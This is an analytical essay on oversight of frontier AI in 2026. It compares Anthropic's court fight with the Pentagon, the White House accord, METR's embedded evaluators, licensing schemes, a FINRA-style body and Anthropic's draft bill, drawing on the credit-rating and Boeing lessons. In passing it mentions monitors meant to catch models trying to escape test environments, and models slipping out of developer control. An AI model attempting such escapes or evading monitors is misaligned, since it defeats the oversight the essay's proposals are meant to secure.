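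On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then, so the second designation remained in force.

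### Is an elected government accountable?

Hegseth's contrast between the president and "unelected tech executives" is partly fair, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question officials under oath. But Bovens's test applies to particular decisions, and an election is a poor way to question one of them, because voters judge a president every four years on everything from prices to wars. They also cannot judge an order they have never heard of, or one whose reasons are secret.

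The government explained the designation poorly. Hegseth announced it on a Friday, and Michael did not write the four-page memorandum justifying it until the following Monday. Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued. The law required Hegseth to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures officials had considered.

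A court in California got the government to drop its most alarming argument, which no newspaper or customer had been able to do. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic would probably alter or even shut off Claude before or during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model after delivering it. A week later, Michael did not repeat the claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates.

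Courts are a less reliable check when officials cite national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with wartime military supply. That comparison may have made the government's case look stronger than it was, because other developers were watching to learn the consequences of refusing.

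The Fable directive does worse on the same test because Anthropic never challenged it in court, so no judge made the government defend its unpublished reasons. The official whose bureau issued it did have to answer questions in Congress, while no Anthropic executive had to do the same about Project Glasswing.

The directive does no better under the theories of legitimacy. Scharpf's output legitimacy requires results that somebody can examine. Pettit worries about the state's power over citizens as much as about private power, and he does not think elections alone make state power safe, because a majority can elect a government that treats some people arbitrarily. Election gives officials a much better claim than a company has to write the rules, but they must still follow those rules and explain how they applied them.

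People abroad also can't hold American officials to account through elections. The directive barred foreign nationals from Fable wherever they lived, and Project Glasswing began with American organisations. Staff at a hospital in Nairobi, for example, could not vote against the officials who cut off their access in June, and they had no way to appeal to the company that had left the hospital out in April.

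## Can private oversight work under public supervision?

Private inspectors can hire faster than a government and pay more, but they cannot order a company to stop. Many proposals for overseeing frontier models therefore pair private inspectors with a public authority, and the proposals differ mainly in how much that authority can do. Under the White House accord, companies arrange their own checks, so the authority has almost nothing to do. A full public regulator would write and enforce all the rules itself.

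Several designs fall between self-regulation by developers and direct regulation by government. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company. Under California's SB 813, the state would approve private inspectors. Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete for developers' business. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 combines paid private evaluators with a court that can halt a model.

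| Design | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | Who pays | Who can block a release | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company | The company | Its board |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, which forms its own view of the risk | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and access | Anthropic | Its board |
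| SB 813 | Private bodies, in plans the state approves | The same bodies | Developers | Nobody, though a developer can lose its certification | The state, by withdrawing a body's approval |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets the outcome; private regulators write the detailed rules | Licensed private regulators | Developers | Depends on the powers in the licence | Government |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body | Probably industry | The body, once review becomes compulsory | A public agency, if Congress follows the FINRA model |
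| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, with almost no room for later rules | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Developers | A federal judge, at the department's request | Higher courts |
| Full public regulator | An agency, under a statute | The agency | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The agency | Courts and the legislature |

### The accord's four layers

The two-page accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A company first needs controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the problems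 are fixed.

An outside auditor with direct access to the directors could catch a company that neglects its own procedures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pushed for faster testing. Those employees could have taken their concerns to such an auditor.

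However, the auditor has no common standard to apply. If a company decides that its monitoring only needs to catch half of a model's attempts to escape a test environment, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the audited companies will be setting their own. The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Zuckerberg described them as a start, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

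### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei proposed in September that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic began on 15 October, giving six METR staff laptops, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have.

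METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), no other evaluator has this much access so far. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

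These terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers had to rely on its goodwill.

Two METR reports of 5 November show what close access can reveal. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an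 overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's policy sets its AI research threshold at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have known how close the judgement was without an outsider who could read both versions. But METR had no authority to rule that the threshold had been crossed or to require any response.

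Readers also had to take much of the analysis on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the project was separate from the new embedded arrangement, so it is not a fair test of the October terms.

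McCandlish's argument is a decent reason to keep such evidence from rivals, but it does not apply to a government official who can read the full text and keep it secret. Public supervision would be most useful here because someone with no stake in the company could check whether the hidden evidence supports the published conclusion.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which METR also needs for its own research. No law obliges Anthropic to continue METR's access, so an evaluator can be financially independent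 and still have a reason to avoid angering the company it assesses.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for public authorities that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct, and METR has neither power. The examiners also outnumber METR's team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

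Staffing would be harder if other companies followed, because placing six people with each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, more than METR's whole staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study that covered four companies at once, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined one kind of risk over a single month, a much smaller job than continuous inspection.

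### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to create a market for private regulation. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it. Every developer must hire one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients don't achieve the required outcome.

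A government might require, for example, that no public model give a novice working help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might insist on filters and pay people to attack them, while another might have developers remove dangerous material from the training data. Officials would not have to know in advance which method was better, because they would test models from each regulator's clients and compare how often the models gave dangerous help.

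The scheme therefore works only if officials can measure the outcome. That is fairly easy for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for a government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be rare, so a lax regulator could go years without one among its clients. The government would have to run demanding tests of its own to tell a lax regulator from a strict one, and those tests need many of the same experts whose scarcity made private regulators attractive.

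California has moved towards a voluntary version. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. The original bill would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Later versions call these bodies independent verification organisations. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2 December 2026) that California would soon start designating and overseeing such organisations.

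State approval of inspectors improves on Illinois's audits, where the developer hires an independent auditor, because officials can exclude inspectors who are incompetent or too deferential to developers. The legal protection in the original bill is harder to defend. It would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but if a model was certified by mistake, people injured by it would have had more difficulty suing.

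### How FINRA works under the SEC

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

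FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that a firm generally has to join before it can sell securities to the American public. It writes rules for its member firms, examines their records, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees, and its board has more public members than industry representatives.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises each part of this work. It must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh, and then to a federal court. FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own rules.

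The courts treat this supervision as a condition of FINRA's power, because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate public authority to private organisations. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, because a federal commission could reject or change them. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules on policy grounds. Congress then gave the commission that power.

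The most relevant case for frontier models is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA wanted to use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. In a preliminary ruling, the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling the firm before that review, because the firm could have gone out of business before any public official looked at the case. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue.

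A private AI body that could block a release on its own might face the same objection. A developer cannot get back three months lost to a wrongful block, much as a broker cannot easily recover from expulsion. Congress would probably need to let a public agency review a block before it took effect, or at least within days. That agency would need staff who could understand the technical findings quickly, so a FINRA for AI would reduce the government's need for experts without removing it.

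FINRA's record is also disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which finds "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with SEC oversight. Bernard Madoff ran his fraud from a firm that FINRA and its predecessor examined repeatedly. FINRA maintained that the fraudulent advisory business lay outside its jurisdiction, but the SEC had jurisdiction and missed the fraud too. The case is therefore better evidence that private and public regulators can both miss the same fraud than that private regulators are worse.

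A more basic problem with the comparison to brokers is that FINRA started with federal securities law to enforce, and no equivalent exists for frontier AI. The new body would therefore have to decide for itself how much danger is acceptable, which is the choice private experts have the weakest claim to make. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Their disagreement suggests that some developers expect such a body to constrain them and others do not mind if it does.

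### Five questions at the Council on Foreign Relations

The Council on Foreign Relations published its analysis nine days after Hassabis's essay. Two of the three writers had been senior AI officials, one at the National Security Agency and the other at NIST. All three accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but say its designers still have to settle five matters: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

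Measurement may be the hardest problem. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's records with a rule, but AI testers have no settled science to rely on. Tests become too easy as models improve, models change after they are tested, and reports often leave out how uncertain the results are. An oversight body that had to call a model "safe" or "unsafe" would be claiming more than its tests could support. It could still report which attacks it tried, how often they worked and what it did not have time to examine.

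Access is easier to secure because Congress can require it. The July analysis describes testers who worked at a company's discretion, under confidentiality agreements and on one release at a time. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has since improved on this, but only at one company. Skilled people remain scarce under any design a government chooses, although a private body could pay them more than the civil service.

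FINRA has had little reason to worry about national security because its examinations do not produce information that is sensitive in that way. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Security agencies could protect it, but they might also turn it into an extension of their own work. If they stayed away entirely, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them. Congress could reduce this conflict by making the agencies responsible for the body's secrets and a civilian authority responsible for its decisions.

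Foreign governments may not see an American body funded by American companies as legitimate. The Council's writers also doubt that Americans would trust an organisation that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. That worry is fair, but adding those subjects to a review of up to 30 days would overload it and invite the lobbying that Ball fears. Other agencies could handle those subjects better, as long as nobody presented a certificate for hacking and biological risks as approval of the model as a whole.

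To protect independence, the Council proposal would have neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while companies would pay only for shared testing equipment.

### When issuers paid for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. This changed little while each agency had thousands of small clients, because no single client mattered much. It became dangerous when a few large banks started producing enormous numbers of securities made from home loans.

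A bank could ask several credit rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one that gave the most favorable view. It could also use an agency's published methods to adjust a bundle of loans until it just qualified for the top grade, AAA. Financial regulators had written ratings into their rules, so many investors had to buy highly rated securities or could hold less capital against them. Demand for ratings therefore depended little on their accuracy.

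In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had given its top rating, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it did so about 30 times every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year. An agency that became stricter than its rivals lost the banks' business, so banks didn't need to offer bribes to get high ratings.

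Any design in which developers choose and pay their evaluators can repeat this problem. The accord and Illinois's audits both use this design. Banning fees that depend on the result does not prevent the problem, because evaluators still want to be hired again the next year. Regulatory markets have the same weakness unless officials can detect lenient regulators. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but donations would be an unreliable way to fund inspectors for a whole industry.

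A public authority could charge developers a levy and assign evaluators itself. The industry would still pay, but a tough evaluator would not lose clients. Developers would be less able to choose the team that knew their systems best, which is a drawback when experts are scarce. The authority could reduce this problem by keeping an evaluator with the same developer for several years and moving it only on a schedule the developer does not control.

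### When Boeing certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers check on its behalf whether parts of a design meet its rules. This makes sense because Boeing has far more engineers than the FAA could hire. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, or about one official for every 33 Boeing employees.

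The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and increased how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change, and in a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

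Pressure on the delegates made it harder for the FAA to learn about problems. They legally worked for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by a House committee, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

Unlike CAISI or UK AISI, the FAA had strong powers. It could ground an aircraft or refuse to certify one. But it did not know it needed to use those powers, because important information stayed with the manufacturer. The case is evidence against any AI oversight scheme in which officials see only what a developer's staff or chosen evaluator passes on. It applies most directly to the accord's internal checks, although the employees who carry them out do not have even a nominal duty to the government.

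MCAS also changed after the people responsible for pilot training had assessed it, and frontier models change more often. Embedded evaluators are better placed than a body that tests each model once before release to notice when staff loosen a safeguard or connect the model to new tools. They would need a duty to report such changes directly to the government, and protection from retaliation by the developer if they did.

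### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. The bill is a useful test because a developer that often calls for regulation had put its preferred version into legal language.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that outside evaluators would also regularly review each developer. The developer could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it to the department.

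Evaluators would register with the department, but nobody would license them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rating agencies competed in almost exactly this way, and the department could not correct the problem later because the bill would give it no power to set standards for evaluators.

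The bar for blocking a model is high:

- The model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- Only three causes count: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that slip out of their developers' control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington, who gives no deference to the department or the evaluator.
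- The judge must consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill gives no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud would fall outside the bill's categories. Much else would too, as the summer's events show. The Hugging Face attack did no serious damage, so to justify a halt, officials would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was imminent. They would also have struggled to get an order in the Fable case on the public evidence. There, the bill would have prevented a costly mistake if the bypass was minor, as Anthropic claims, but if officials were right, it would have left a dangerous model on sale while they gathered their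 proof.

The bill would also pre-empt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes critics including Alex Bores, who judged the draft weaker than Anthropic's own June framework.

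Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and crediting Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators and give officials much stronger powers to write rules and shut models down in an emergency. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators better access to information and let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release.

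Anthropic has reason to fear broad executive power. It lost its models for more than two weeks because of an unexplained letter. Bullock acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. But the same limits would protect every other developer, including one with a far more dangerous model and less interest in safety.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said the company would rewrite the pre-emption clause so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the damage threshold as the same as California's, but agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. Anthropic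 was also looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

Cimino compared the bill's blocking power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. The comparison is better than his critics allow. Under workplace safety law, thezvi notes, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the other side, so a court can act quickly enough. The draft's main weakness is what officials would have to prove before the judge could act. A better rule would allow a suspension of a few days on reasonable evidence and require much stronger proof to extend it.

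Cimino added that the government would keep its export controls. The reported text bars every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but Commerce also runs the export controls it used against Fable. Congress would need to decide whether officials could still use those controls to bypass the court. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described the rewrite as a promise.

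### The public capacity every design needs

A government can delegate most of the testing, but some work has to stay with officials who do not depend on the developer:

- **Setting the acceptable risk.** A legislature, or an agency under its instructions, has to decide how much danger the public should bear. Evaluators can then measure models against that decision.
- **Choosing the inspectors.** A public authority should license evaluators, assign them to developers, pay them from a levy and remove bad ones. Otherwise developers will tend to reward leniency.
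- **Seeing the evidence.** Officials need a legal right to unredacted reports, internal models and the evaluators themselves. They also need enough security to be trusted with what they see.
- **Repeating some of the work.** The authority needs its own experts to rerun a sample of tests, chosen without warning. They don't have to match a laboratory's whole staff, but they must be able to recognise a poor evaluation.
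- **Stopping a model.** Somebody in government must be able to suspend a release or internal use for a short time, give written reasons and defend them before a judge within days.

The expert staff would be the hardest to assemble. The FAA had one official for every 33 delegates, too few to notice a crucial change in a familiar kind of machine. With METR's six people at each of six companies, even one official for every three evaluators would mean 12 senior specialists, close to the 15 whom H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire outside the normal pay scales. They would have to supervise the evaluators on top of CAISI's existing work. Supervision would also require money for lawyers, secure computers and the officials' own tests.
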